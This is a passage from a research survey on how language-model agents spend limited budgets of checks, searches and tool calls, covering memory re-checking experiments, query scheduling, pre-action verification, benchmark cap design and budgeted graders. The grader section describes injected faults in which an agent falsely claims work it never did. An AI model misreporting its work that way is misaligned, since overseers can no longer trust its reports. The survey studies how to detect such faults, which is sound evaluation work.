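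Giving −1 to any attempt that overspent generally made agents best at staying within budget, while a penalty that grew gradually with the overspend most often led to the highest success within budget. The penalty affects what agents learn because an agent near its limit can either stop and earn 0 or continue and risk overspending. If overspending earns −1, continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in time is above 50%, but if overspending also earns 0, any chance is enough.

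The best of these agents did better than one that saw the same budget information in training but was rewarded only for success, so stating the budget was not enough. The gains carried over to budgets not used in training and, for step limits, to a new benchmark. These measures show that the agents adapted their work to the budget, but not whether they dropped the least useful calls.

*One Policy, Any Budget* trained a search agent with budgets of one to five searches. At first the agent saw a counter and instructions for weighing each search, and later it saw only the total. A correct answer earned a bonus for unused searches, but the bonus was smaller on questions the agent usually got wrong. Giving the full bonus on every question lowered accuracy on one dataset from 37.5% to 35.4%, which suggests that pressure to save searches hurts accuracy on hard questions.

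The researchers also trained a version with no bonus and compared the two on the same roughly 12,600 questions. The agent with the bonus got 417 questions right that the other missed, and missed 77 that the other got right. It had searches left on only 41 of those 77, so stopping early can explain at most 41 of these losses. The published figures imply that it averaged about 1.1 searches per question, compared with 1.5 for the other. An agent that simply cut searches at random would probably have lost more questions than it gained, although two separately trained models will always differ on some.

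The test on unseen budgets is less convincing. Accuracy on one small set of questions rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, a difference of two or three questions. On HotpotQA with a budget of six, the agent averaged about 1.1 searches, so a larger budget rarely constrained it, and it could do well without having learned anything about how to ration its searches.

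## Which stored information agents re-check

Most facts that an agent stores about a company or a customer can change later, unlike the positions of the ships in Battleship. In EnterpriseArena, for example, the accounts went out of date when agents left the books open. An agent with a limited number of checks therefore has to decide which stored facts to look up again.

### What an old reading is worth

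Suppose a fact has two possible values, such as whether a supplier is reliable, and flips with probability p each month. An old reading is still right if the fact has flipped an even number of times since then. After n months, the probability of this is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the term in brackets is 0.9, so confidence in a reading that was certain at first falls to 77% after six months and 64% after twelve. It keeps falling towards 50%, where the old reading is no better than a guess.

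Suppose the agent must act on the fact once and loses $100 if it has the wrong value. It can pay for a new check that is always right. Without the check, its best choice is to follow the old reading, so the check is worth $100 times the probability that the old reading is wrong.

| Age of reading | Chance it is still right | Most the agent should pay for a new check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | $5.00 |
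| 2 months | 90.5% | $9.50 |
| 3 months | 86% | $13.55 |
| 6 months | 77% | $23.43 |
| 12 months | 64% | $35.88 |
| 24 months | 54% | $46.01 |

If a check costs $10, the agent should buy one when the reading is at least three months old. If it costs more than $50, the agent should never buy one, because a guess loses only $50 on average.

An agent that uses the fact every month should check sooner, because a new reading also improves its later decisions. If it pays $10 only when the check is worth that much for the current month's decision, it checks every three months and loses an average of $8.17 a month to checks and mistakes. Checking every two months lowers the average loss to $7.50. As in the tiger game, counting only the immediate benefit leads to too few checks.

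Facts change at different rates and some mistakes do more harm than others, so the oldest reading is not always the best one to check. Knowing where a reading came from also doesn't show whether it is still true. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way for groups of agents to manage shared memories, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains genuine and traceable after someone has cancelled the booking.

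### Six memories and two checks

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests which memories agents check when one memory may be out of date. The agent manages growth for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents and analysts. Each memory summarises an archived record. On day 76, a competitor is offering low prices and fewer new customers are finishing set-up. The agent can choose from five responses, including simpler set-up and promotional pricing. Before choosing, it can request the records behind at most two memories.

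One memory is about an earlier discount that raised new accounts by 31% and revenue by 18% but hurt renewals, and it includes advice not to repeat the discount. On day 79 the competitor cuts its prices again, which makes a discount more tempting, and the agent must decide whether to offer one without further checks.

Nakayashiki varied three things:

- The discount memory either contained the constraint (the harm to renewals and the advice against repeating the discount) or had neutral text in its place.
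- The constraint either still held or had lapsed on day 68, when a new analysis found that the harm to renewals was an error and approved discounts. An agent that requested the record behind the discount memory also received the new analysis.
- The archive either returned the two records that the agent had requested or replaced one of them. The replacement was either the discount record or a randomly chosen other record.

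Six models (Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) each played every combination 25 times, for 1,800 episodes in all. A second run of the same size used new wording.

The agents always used both checks. When the memory contained the constraint, they requested that memory's record in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in the second. When neutral text replaced the constraint, they requested the same record in 66.9% and 72.9%. An agent that picked two memories at random would request it in 33.3% of episodes.

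When the constraint had lapsed, agents still followed it in about three-quarters of decisions (77.3% in the first run, 74.7% in the second, and 74.7% in a different scenario about choosing a supplier). Agents that saw the new analysis had little trouble using it. In the first two runs, all 69 agents that requested the discount record chose the discount, compared with three of the 231 that did not request it.

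The next table covers episodes where the constraint had lapsed and shows how often agents made the decision that the newest record supported. The right-hand column is for episodes in which the archive replaced one of the agent's two choices with the record the constraint was based on.

| Run | Agent's own two checks | One check replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 22.7% | 96.7% |
| New wording | 25.3% | 98.0% |
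| Choosing a supplier | 25.3% | 86.7% |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected | 24.0% | 97.3% |
| First run repeated in mixed order | 16.0% | 96.7% |
| Ten other models | 36.8% | 98.8% |

In the original supplier scenario, the contract expired in three days but the new supplier needed six weeks to start, so some agents had a good reason not to switch even after seeing the newest record. The corrected version removed this conflict.

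Replacing a check with the record for another memory had little effect, so the improvement did not come merely from receiving an unrequested record. But a developer could not use the replacement policy, because it relies on knowing in advance which memory matters.

Models differed widely in what they re-checked, and the same model could behave differently across scenarios. Opus 5 never checked the discount constraint in the first run, while Sonnet 5 checked it in 76% of the episodes where it had lapsed. Haiku 4.5 never checked it in those episodes, but it checked the equivalent constraint every time in the corrected supplier scenario.

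### More checks

Nakayashiki also varied the number of checks from one to four, which shows directly how the cap affects what agents look at.

| Checks allowed | Agents that checked the constraint | Expected from random choice | Gain in right decisions from forcing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
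| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

The agents used almost all their checks, so the cap did limit them. They gave the constraint low priority but did not avoid it altogether. When they had four checks, they chose to check it more often than chance would predict, and forcing them to check it had much less effect.

### Checking the plan they already have

The agents' preference for other memories fits an earlier study by Nakayashiki, *Verification allocation in inherited agent memory* (2026). According to Nakayashiki's summary, agents allowed few checks used them mainly on memories that supported their existing plan, and they checked a memory much less often when it contained a constraint. Every constraint in that study was true, so it could not show whether checking constraints less often did any harm.

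A later study, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), measured the preference when agents had only one check. Without advice on where to look, six models used it on the memory behind their current plan in 88.3% of episodes and on the discount memory in 1.7%. In another experiment, the prompt described two plans, and a single character marked which was active. Switching that character changed the share of checks that went to the discount memory by 78 percentage points, and by 82 in a repeat. Both plans were in the prompt either way, so the agents were responding to which one was marked active.

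Agents often have good reason to check the information behind their current plan, because they are about to act on it. But if the check confirms the plan, the agent does what it would have done without checking, and it still doesn't know whether a rejected alternative has become better, which was the important question in the discount scenario.

### When skipping a constraint is reasonable

It can be rational not to re-check a constraint that looks settled. Re-checking is worth roughly the probability that the constraint has lapsed times the loss from obeying a lapsed constraint. If that probability is 5% and the loss is $100, the check is worth $5. If a memory behind the current plan has a 20% chance of being wrong, and relying on it when it is wrong would also lose $100, checking it is worth $20. An agent with only one check should then use it on the memory.

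The prompt gave agents two further reasons to skip it. It described the inherited memories as generally reliable and stated that "the archive returns the original experiment record for whichever you choose". An agent that took this literally would not expect a newer analysis, only a record repeating the warning it had already read in the memory. When the memory omitted the warning, the original record might have contained something new, so requesting it made more sense. This could explain part of the large difference between the two versions of the memory. Nakayashiki points out that the sentence about the archive may have weakened agents' response to information about newer records, but did not test a different wording.

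Skipping the check led to worse decisions when the constraint had lapsed. In the first run, forcing the check improved 74 decisions in 100 in those cases and changed almost nothing when the constraint still held. Nakayashiki acknowledges that the results don't show that skipping was a poor choice given what the agent knew at the time, because nobody knows how often such constraints lapse in real use. If one in 20 had lapsed, forcing the check would improve about four decisions in 100.

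Even this small gain would be worthwhile in the experiment, because giving up one of the other checks did no measurable harm. But the discount memory was the only one that could be out of date. In a real archive, the check the agent gives up might have revealed a different change.

### Advice about where to look

Agents can choose better checks when the prompt tells them what kind of memory to look for. Nakayashiki added a one-sentence rule to the prompt, telling agents to prefer memories that limit one of the possible actions. Three memories contained such constraints, but only the discount constraint could lapse. When agents could make only one check, the rule raised the share that checked the discount memory from 0.3% to 43.7%, somewhat above the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three.

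With two checks, the share rose from 10.0% to 99.7%. Right decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150 when the constraint had lapsed, and the rule did no clear harm when the constraint still held. The rule doesn't identify which constraint has lapsed, and it worked so well partly because the lapsed constraint applied to the most tempting action. It might fail if the important change concerned a different memory.

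Two other kinds of guidance did not help. A rule to prefer the oldest memories had no effect on how often agents allowed one check looked at the discount memory, which was only the third oldest. The successful rule is therefore unlikely to have worked just by adding a sentence to the prompt. In a separate test, each memory displayed the date of its latest source record, which can show that something has changed but not whether the change matters to the decision. Three of the six memories had newer records. The share of agents checking the discount memory went from 19.3% to 15.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. More of them checked another memory whose newer record contained nothing important.

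Whether agents follow advice to check a memory can depend on how the advice refers to it. In the later study, Nakayashiki pointed the agent to the discount memory either by its identifier or by describing it as a record that could invalidate a direction the agent wasn't planning to take. The identifier raised the share of agents that checked the memory from 1.7% to 56.2%, and the description raised it to 91.2%. The three GPT-5.6 models followed both forms every time. Opus 5 ignored the identifier in all 40 episodes and followed the description in all 40, but when a later test gave it both, it checked the memory in only two of 40. On a separate set of nine models, the description's advantage was only 7.2 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

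A better check also doesn't guarantee a better decision. When Nakayashiki let the agents continue to a final choice, the description moved Opus 5 towards the choice that the newest record supported but Claude Fable 5.1 away from it.

### Many instructions, few status checks

An agent may also have to check the same thing repeatedly while it waits for a change. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to release an order when its inspection status changes to "passed". Even if the agent remembers the instruction perfectly, it must log in to a supplier's website to find out whether to act. An agent with many such instructions must divide a limited number of checks among them.

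Di and colleagues used PM-Bench, which simulates a week of events and instructions. At each step, the agent can query a clock and status channels, and one query can serve several instructions. In the tests with the tightest budgets, every query used the same amount of the budget, and the agent could make at most two per step. The score is an F1 that rewards carrying out due actions and penalises carrying out others.

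In the BudgetPM system, a language model turns the instructions into a structured list, but a much smaller statistical model determines what to check. It scores each possible query using information available beforehand, such as how urgent an instruction is. Software then makes the highest-scoring queries that are above a threshold and fit the budget.

The system comes in two main versions, which differ in how the small model learns:

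- BudgetPM-Static learns from recorded weeks whether each query would have improved the decision at that step.
- BudgetPM-Sequential learns from the best schedule for the whole week. Software finds this schedule afterwards by dynamic programming, using the recorded result of every query. The small model learns to imitate the schedule without seeing the future, using extra information such as the remaining budget, the time left and the number of recent queries.

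To measure the benefit of planning ahead, Di and colleagues also trained a short-sighted version. It had the same information as Sequential but learned from a schedule in which each step's queries were the best for that step alone. The table gives average scores over 30 new weeks and includes a version that queried at regular intervals.

| Queries allowed per week | Regular intervals | Short-sighted | Sequential |
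|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.566 | 0.634 | 0.648 |
| 21 | 0.598 | 0.714 | 0.725 |
| 31 | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| 42 | 0.646 | 0.758 | 0.758 |

Planning ahead helped with 10 or 21 queries. With 31 or more, the short-sighted schedule was already the best in the training weeks, so the two versions learned identical policies. More queries kept helping for a while, but the benefit levelled off. On another set of weeks, Static scored 0.819 with about 89 queries, while an agent that made every relevant query used about 195 and scored 0.820.

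The best hand-designed schedule prioritized checking the clock when an instruction's expected time was near. With 10 or 21 queries, Sequential beat it by 1.92 to 2.58 F1 points (out of 100) across two sets of 30 weeks. The hand-designed schedule needed about 50% more queries to match Sequential's results with 10 queries, and 20% more to match its results with 21.

A simpler method kept Static's scores but raised or lowered the threshold according to the remaining budget and time. It came closer to Sequential, trailing it by only about 0.4 to 1.2 points, so most of Sequential's advantage over the hand-designed schedules could be achieved without learning from a full week's plan.

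The policies differed mainly in how quickly they used their queries. With a budget of 10, Static made an average of 7.5 queries in the first quarter of the week and had none left for the second half. Sequential, which was trained to plan ahead, made 3.7 in the first quarter, 5.3 in the second and one in the third, but still had none left for the final quarter.

Di and colleagues also kept the budget at 21 queries and added 21 more events that an agent could detect only by checking. The best possible schedule then beat the best short-sighted one by 0.65 points, but it had no advantage without the extra events. Sequential's lead over the learned short-sighted version grew from 0.41 to 0.84 points. This supports their conclusion that planning matters when there are more useful checks than the budget allows. But Sequential was already ahead when perfect planning offered no benefit, so part of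 its lead probably comes from something else, such as being less affected by imperfect predictions.

These results are about a small model trained for scheduling, and don't show how well a language model would ration the same queries itself.

### Looking for evidence against an action

An agent can also check its understanding of a task just before it acts. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the amount and the names on the invitation and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. Every check would support the planned payment because the agent would have looked only for evidence that it was right.

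Their method, BlackSwan, applies to any action that would change the environment. Before the action runs, the agent goes through three stages:

1. It predicts what the action will accomplish.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong and links each one to a part of the code it is about to run. It must finish the list before collecting any new evidence.
3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen or by reading more data. If the evidence confirms any of them, it drafts a different action, which goes through the same stages if it would also change something. A suspicion that the agent cannot settle doesn't block the action.

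In the dinner example, the agent might suspect that someone on the invitation did not attend, and read the messages before requesting any money.

Oh and colleagues tested the method mainly on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. On its 417 harder tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% when it acted without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best rival method, ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an action's conditions hold, reached 69.8%. With extended reasoning switched off, the model completed 81.5% with BlackSwan and 56.3% with the best rival method.

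ACCORD differs from BlackSwan in several ways, so Oh and colleagues also varied two features of their own method, with extended reasoning turned off. The agent looked for evidence either for or against the action, and it either wrote down beforehand what it would test or decided as it went along.

| What the agent looked for | Wrote the list first | Decided while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
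| Evidence for the action | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action helped only when the agent first had to commit to a written list of suspicions. Without the list, it could drop an awkward suspicion or raise only those it expected to dismiss. Writing the list also helped when the agent looked for supporting evidence, so BlackSwan's advantage over its rivals does not come only from looking for evidence against the action.

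BlackSwan also collected more new information. It made 0.76 new reads per verification on tasks it completed and 0.91 on tasks it failed, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for ACCORD. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures and 11.3% of BlackSwan's, no check reached the app where the error was.

On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many of the harder tasks as the agent without verification, but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as many tokens. The weakest model gained the most. GLM-5.3-Flash already completed 77.5% without verification, and rose to 83.5% with BlackSwan. Some of the extra tokens went to redrafting, because BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. If the user's instructions are ambiguous, BlackSwan can raise the same suspicion about every new draft, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent should then ask the user.

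BlackSwan lets the agent read as much as it needs to test the suspicions on its list. An agent with only two reads, like those with the six memories, would also have to decide which suspicions to leave untested. Oh and colleagues did not study that choice.

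## Comparing the cases, and what a score under a budget can show

The seven cases differ in what the agent cannot see and what it gives up to look. The table describes the main experiment in each.

| Case | Hidden state | Does it change? | What a check uses up | Did the limit bind? | Reference policy | Budget levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | The company's true accounts | Yes, monthly | One of 20 calls and $5,000 of score; closing the books takes the month's action | The cap did not, for the first 11 models | None; two professionals played | One |
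| Collaborative Battleship | Ship positions | No | One of 15 questions | Probably for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, not for GPT-5 | A rule that looks one question ahead | One |
| Medical diagnosis | The patient's disease | No | The test's listed price, and $300 per visit | Yes, it halved the bill | None | Several |
| Web search | The answer and the page that holds it | No | One of the permitted calls | Rarely at 30 searches for Gemini 2.5 Pro, never at 100 | None | 10, 30 and 100 |
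| Coding with paid tests | The file's format | No | Part of the reward | Mainly when the agent had estimates of the format | Exact for the related box puzzle | Four price ratios |
| Training under limits | The page or fact the task needs | Mostly no | A step, or part of the reward | Yes at five steps | None for web tasks | Several, during training |
| Stored information | Which memory is out of date | Yes, before the agent arrives | One of two requests | Yes, agents used both | A forced check of the memory that matters | One to four requests |

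When an agent should check depends on whether the hidden state changes. Llama 4 Scout asked nearly all its Battleship questions at the start, but because the ships don't move, it lost only the chance to aim some of those questions better later. GPT-5.4 also made many of its checks early in EnterpriseArena, where the state does change, and its information went out of date.

For example, suppose an agent uses a fact every month for a year, and the fact has a 5% chance of flipping each month. The agent has three perfectly reliable checks. If it uses all three in the first month, the second and third add nothing, and it acts on a wrong value in an average of 2.4 of the 12 months. If it checks in months one, five and nine, the average falls to 0.8. If the fact could not change, one check would be enough for the whole year.

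The table can't show that a changing environment causes agents to neglect repeat checks, because the cases also differ in their models, their prompts and how much of the budget each check uses. A direct test would keep Battleship's other rules but let a ship move every ten shots.

### Finding out whether a cap binds

Counting the runs that end at the cap is a useful start, but it can overstate or understate the cap's effect. In the web search experiments by Liu and colleagues, a cap of 30 often stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet raising it barely improved accuracy. GPT-5 stayed well below the cap in Battleship, but it may have asked fewer questions because it had information about the cap.

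A better test is to raise the cap and compare behaviour and score. If neither changes, the old cap was not limiting the agent. If the agent makes more checks but scores no higher, the old cap limited its behaviour without lowering its score.

When an agent stops far below the cap, raising the cap further is unlikely to reveal much. Liu and colleagues instead told the agent, whenever it proposed an answer, that it still had budget left and should look at more sources. They stopped once it had declined to use any tool five times in a row. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, so the agent had missed at least some correct answers by stopping early.

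### What the agent knows about the limit

A cap can cut an agent off, and it can also make the agent plan differently if the agent knows about it. Researchers can measure the first effect by comparing runs with and without an enforced cap when the prompt doesn't mention a cap. They can measure the second by enforcing the cap in every run and comparing a prompt that states it with one that contains a neutral sentence instead. Nabi and colleagues made both comparisons in their program-repair study, and only being cut off had a clear effect.

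A prompt can also leave out part of the rules, as the general prompts in EnterpriseArena and Battleship did. Researchers could test for misunderstandings by copying a run partway through and asking the agent how many checks it has left and how the next one would affect its score. If it answers incorrectly, its choices are poor evidence of how it weighs the drawbacks of checking.

### Prices too small to matter

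How much a penalty for checking matters depends on what success is worth. If success is worth V and each check subtracts c, a check is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than c/V. In EnterpriseArena, that threshold was about one in 20,000.

In the file-reading task from *Calibrate-Then-Act*, each check multiplies the reward by a discount γ, so to be worthwhile it has to raise the chance of success from p to more than p/γ. With a discount of 0.77, a check has to raise a 60% chance of success above 78%. An agent that ignored the penalty for checking would lose almost nothing in EnterpriseArena but could lose a lot in the file-reading task.

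Recalculating the ranking without the charge for tool calls shows whether the charge affected it. Han and colleagues published averages that allow a rough version of this check for EnterpriseArena. The model that used tools most made 4.2 more calls a month than the model that used them least. Over a full run, those extra calls would cost about $2.8 million, while average scores ranged from 0 to $78.8 million. Without the charge, only Llama-3-8B ($16.1 million) and Qwen3.5-397B ($16.0 million) would change places, assuming that each model's surviving runs made calls at its average rate.

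### Five calls for ten fields

A cap on calls counts every call equally, however much data it returns. Suppose a task requires all ten fields of a customer record and the cap is five calls. An agent that reads one field per call sees only half of them and fails, while an agent that fetches all ten in a single query passes with four calls left.

If both agents had the same tools, the second used them more efficiently. If only the second agent's software offered a query for the whole record, the difference in score comes from the software. Either way, both agents knew which fields they needed, so the difference doesn't show that one was better at judging what to check.

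Designers can make checks more equal by limiting what each one returns. Grand and colleagues restricted the spotter in Battleship to yes-or-no answers, which provide at most one bit of information each, because a captain could otherwise ask for the coordinates of every ship.

Limits on time and tokens also have problems. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, limited coding agents by time because a single step could be anything from reading a file to training a model. But how much an agent can do in a given time depends on the speed of the model and the computer. In their experiments, running tools took 54% to 73% of the time, and the typical number of steps per minute ranged from 3.6 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 7.2 for the smallest Qwen model. A token limit doesn't depend on speed, but Liu and colleagues chose to cap calls partly because it is hard to set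 a sensible token limit in advance for a task with many steps.

Measuring the same runs in calls, records returned, tokens and time would show whether the agents' order by efficiency depends on the unit. If it does, a ranking under a cap in one unit may not hold under a cap in another.

### DetourBench: a cap based on the shortest route

The tasks in *DetourBench* (2026) are small enough for software to find the minimum number of actions needed to solve each one. The agent opens records to gather evidence for a decision, such as which freight plan to approve. A record may reveal links to other records or a credential that unlocks them, and anything the agent has discovered stays directly available. The agent can request several records at once, but each one counts as a separate access. Invalid and repeated requests also count.

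The software finds the minimum by listing every situation the agent could reach with one access, then with two, and so on until it reaches one where the task is solved. A situation consists of the records opened so far, the credentials obtained and whether the task has ended. The search took less than a third of a second even for the largest of the 25 main tasks. The cap is 1.5 times the minimum, rounded up, so a task with a minimum of 12 has a cap of 18.

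Five models attempted each task three times and succeeded in 276 of 375 runs. Success rates ranged from 58.7% for GLM-5.2 to 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 reached the cap, two stopped early, and two ended in a wrong decision that the agent could not undo.

In 47 of the 95, the agent needed at most two more accesses to succeed, provided it chose the right ones. If all 47 had succeeded, the overall success rate would have been 86% instead of 74%. Only 7.6% of the accesses in the failed runs were invalid or repeated.

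This would happen if the cap were too small or if the agents chose badly among the records. The minimum can't distinguish between these explanations, because the software that calculates it starts with the relevant records already identified. An agent, by contrast, may have to open several similar records to find out which one it needs.

Suppose the minimum is 12 accesses and the route includes several points where three records look alike, but only one is right. With no other clues, even the best agent can only open them one at a time, so at each point it makes zero, one or two unnecessary accesses with equal probability. The table shows how often it would run out of accesses before finishing.

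| Cap | Failures with four such points | Failures with six |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (1.25 times the minimum) | 62% | 89% |
| 18 (1.5 times) | 6% | 40% |
| 24 (2 times) | 0% | 0% |

With six such points, the best possible agent would fail 40% of the time at the multiplier DetourBench uses. To tell whether agents fail because they check poorly or because the cap is tight, researchers would need to know how well the best possible agent could do on the real tasks, but the benchmark does not include a reference policy for this. They would also need results at other multipliers, and the published runs all use 1.5.

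On every task, at least one of the five models never ran out of accesses, so none of the caps was impossible to meet. But a model could stay within a cap through luck or background knowledge, and the developers selected most of the tasks partly because the models performed differently on them.

The multiplier also affects which tasks look easy. One task had a minimum of 15 accesses and a cap of 23, and every model solved it every time. GLM-5.2 averaged 21.7 accesses and DeepSeek V4 Pro 21.3. With a multiplier of 1.4, the cap would have been 21, and both models would have failed at least once if they had acted the same way. Researchers can estimate the effect of a lower cap from recorded runs, but testing a higher one requires new runs.

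A separate experiment shows that a task can become much harder even when the shortest route to solving it stays the same. On 40 problems, the researchers removed one sentence that pointed agents to a view of the records at a particular date. The view was still available, so that route did not change, but the average success rate of four models fell by 41 percentage points.

### When more time lowers the score

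Wiedmann and colleagues varied both the time budget and the information given to the agent in the same experiment. The agents had to find and run published scientific models within 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The researchers combined these limits with four levels of information, three sizes of Qwen model, and different settings for reasoning and self-checking, and ran every combination five times on each of four tasks.

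One task was to estimate galaxies' redshift from images. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| Information beyond the task description | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.429 | −0.441 | −0.713 |
| Which scientific model to use | −0.514 | −0.519 | −0.516 |
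| Also how to load and call it | −0.605 | −0.560 | −0.380 |
| Also a full recipe for the task | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

More time lowered the mean score of agents with no extra information and raised it for agents that knew how to call the model. With the full recipe, every completed run matched the reference score, so time made no difference.

Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without enough information may use extra time to keep pursuing a bad approach until it has something to submit. Extra time could also lower the means by letting weaker runs finish, since the means include only runs that submitted an answer. However, the pattern was the same among combinations of settings that produced answers at all three time limits. The evidence that the effect of time depends on information is borderline on this task (p = 0.055).

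Testing at only one time limit could mislead a developer. At five minutes, agents with no extra information had a higher mean score than agents given instructions for calling the model, so a developer might conclude that the instructions did harm. At 20 minutes, the agents with instructions had the higher mean. The choice of measure also matters, because even at five minutes, 24% of completed runs with the instructions scored clearly above zero, compared with 11% of those with no extra information.

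A ranking of models can have the same problem. Across three tasks, more time lowered the smallest Qwen model's average result and raised the largest's, although the decline disappeared in the strictest comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more sensitive to time than the largest Qwen model. Averaged over all three limits, Sonnet closed 83% of the gap between a language model working alone and the scientific models' own scores, while the largest Qwen model closed 87%. Because the two respond so differently to time, their order could well depend on the limit.

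A ranking made at one budget therefore applies to that budget and to the information the agents had. It is more likely to hold at higher caps if no agent came near the original cap, as in the first test of EnterpriseArena. If many runs ended at the cap, as in DetourBench, a small change to the cap could reorder the agents.

### Graders also work within budgets

Software can count ships and cash exactly, but tasks with open-ended results often need a language model as a grader, and the grader may also see only part of the run. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron that uses limited queries to examine the record of the agent's actions and the final state of its environment. In one example, an agent replied only that it had updated a financial report. The grader had to judge 30 criteria, and the record contained 51 events.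 One criterion was whether the agent had looked up a bank account before reporting a total, which the grader could check only in the record.

Without access to the record, Sauron's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.81. Putting the whole record into its prompt raised F1 by only 0.01 and tripled the cost, so limiting the queries lost very little. In another test, the researchers inserted faults into runs, including false claims about work the agent had not done. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of matching clean ones. A rival grader, which by default isn't given the record, flagged 52% of the faulty runs and 43% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished them. A grader like that could give an agent credit for checks the agent never made. Sauron's own developers made the comparison, and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced all the original runs.

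When Sauron's budget runs out, it gets one last turn to decide using the evidence it has already verified. Any criterion still unresolved counts as not met, so the agent being graded can lose credit because the grader ran out of budget. This was rare in the main test. Sauron disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 criteria, 48 times because it read a criterion more strictly. Running out of budget was one of several causes of the other 17 disagreements.

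The problem could be worse in a budget sweep. Sauron's allowance depends on the number of criteria, not the length of the run. Agents with larger budgets will often produce longer records, so the same allowance would cover a smaller share of their work, and the grader could give them lower scores as a result. Researchers can test for this by increasing the grader's allowance and seeing whether the scores change. They should also count unresolved criteria separately from failures.

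### A minimum report

A benchmark that limits checks should test the same agents on the same tasks at several budgets. At least one budget should be low enough that the best policy makes few or no checks, as with a cap of one listen in the tiger problem. Another should be high enough that no run reaches it. The levels in between show where more checks stop helping. The prompt should state the limit at every level. At one or more levels, a version of the prompt with a neutral sentence should serve as a control.

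The report should also include a reference policy for each budget. For a small task like the box puzzle, software can calculate the best policy exactly. For a larger task, researchers can estimate a range for the best policy's score. A reasonable rule that has only the agent's information, like the one in Battleship, gives a lower bound, and a player with full information gives an upper bound. A policy that never checks is also worth including, since one beat two of the three models in Battleship.

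Besides the total number of checks, the report should show which checks the agents made, when they made them, how many returned something new, and how often the agents missed one that would have changed the decision. It should also allow for luck, because a larger budget makes an agent more likely to find the right record by chance. Nakayashiki did this by dividing the share of agents that checked the critical memory by the share expected from random choice. The ratio was 0.51 with two requests and 1.33 with four, so the additional requests changed what the agents prioritized as well as their chance of finding the critical memory.

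Failures to check need separating from failures to use the result. For any check that matters, the overall success rate can be split as follows:

P(right) = P(checked) × P(right if checked) + P(not checked) × P(right if not checked)

In Nakayashiki's first run, 32 of the 150 agents with a lapsed constraint checked it, and all 32 decided correctly. Of the 118 that didn't check, two decided correctly. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.213 × 1 + 0.787 × 0.017 = 0.227, and almost all the room for improvement was in making the check. The split alone doesn't prove this, because agents that choose to check may differ from those that don't, but forcing the check provided the missing evidence.

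The astronomy questions in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues show the opposite failure. A specialist model answered 67% of them correctly, while a general language model working alone answered 97% correctly. Nearly every agent relied on the specialist anyway. The researchers then added a tool that scored the agent's current answers. The medium-sized Qwen agent used it in 92% of runs, and its predictions of its own score became almost exact on average. Yet it rarely found the better method, and its accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.5%.

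Finally, the report should show how much results vary between runs, including runs that never finish. In the main experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, 42% of the combinations of settings produced an answer in some runs and not in others. On the three tasks where the specialist model was stronger, differences between combinations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from repeating the same combination. If r is the share explained, the reliability of an average over n runs is

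nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.394, reliability is 0.39 for one run, 0.66 for three and 0.76 for five. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, takes six or seven runs. The value of r will differ on other benchmarks and has to be estimated for each. Repeating runs doesn't replace adding tasks. Claude Opus 5 made 75 runs in DetourBench, but they covered only 25 tasks, and all three of its failures were on the same one.
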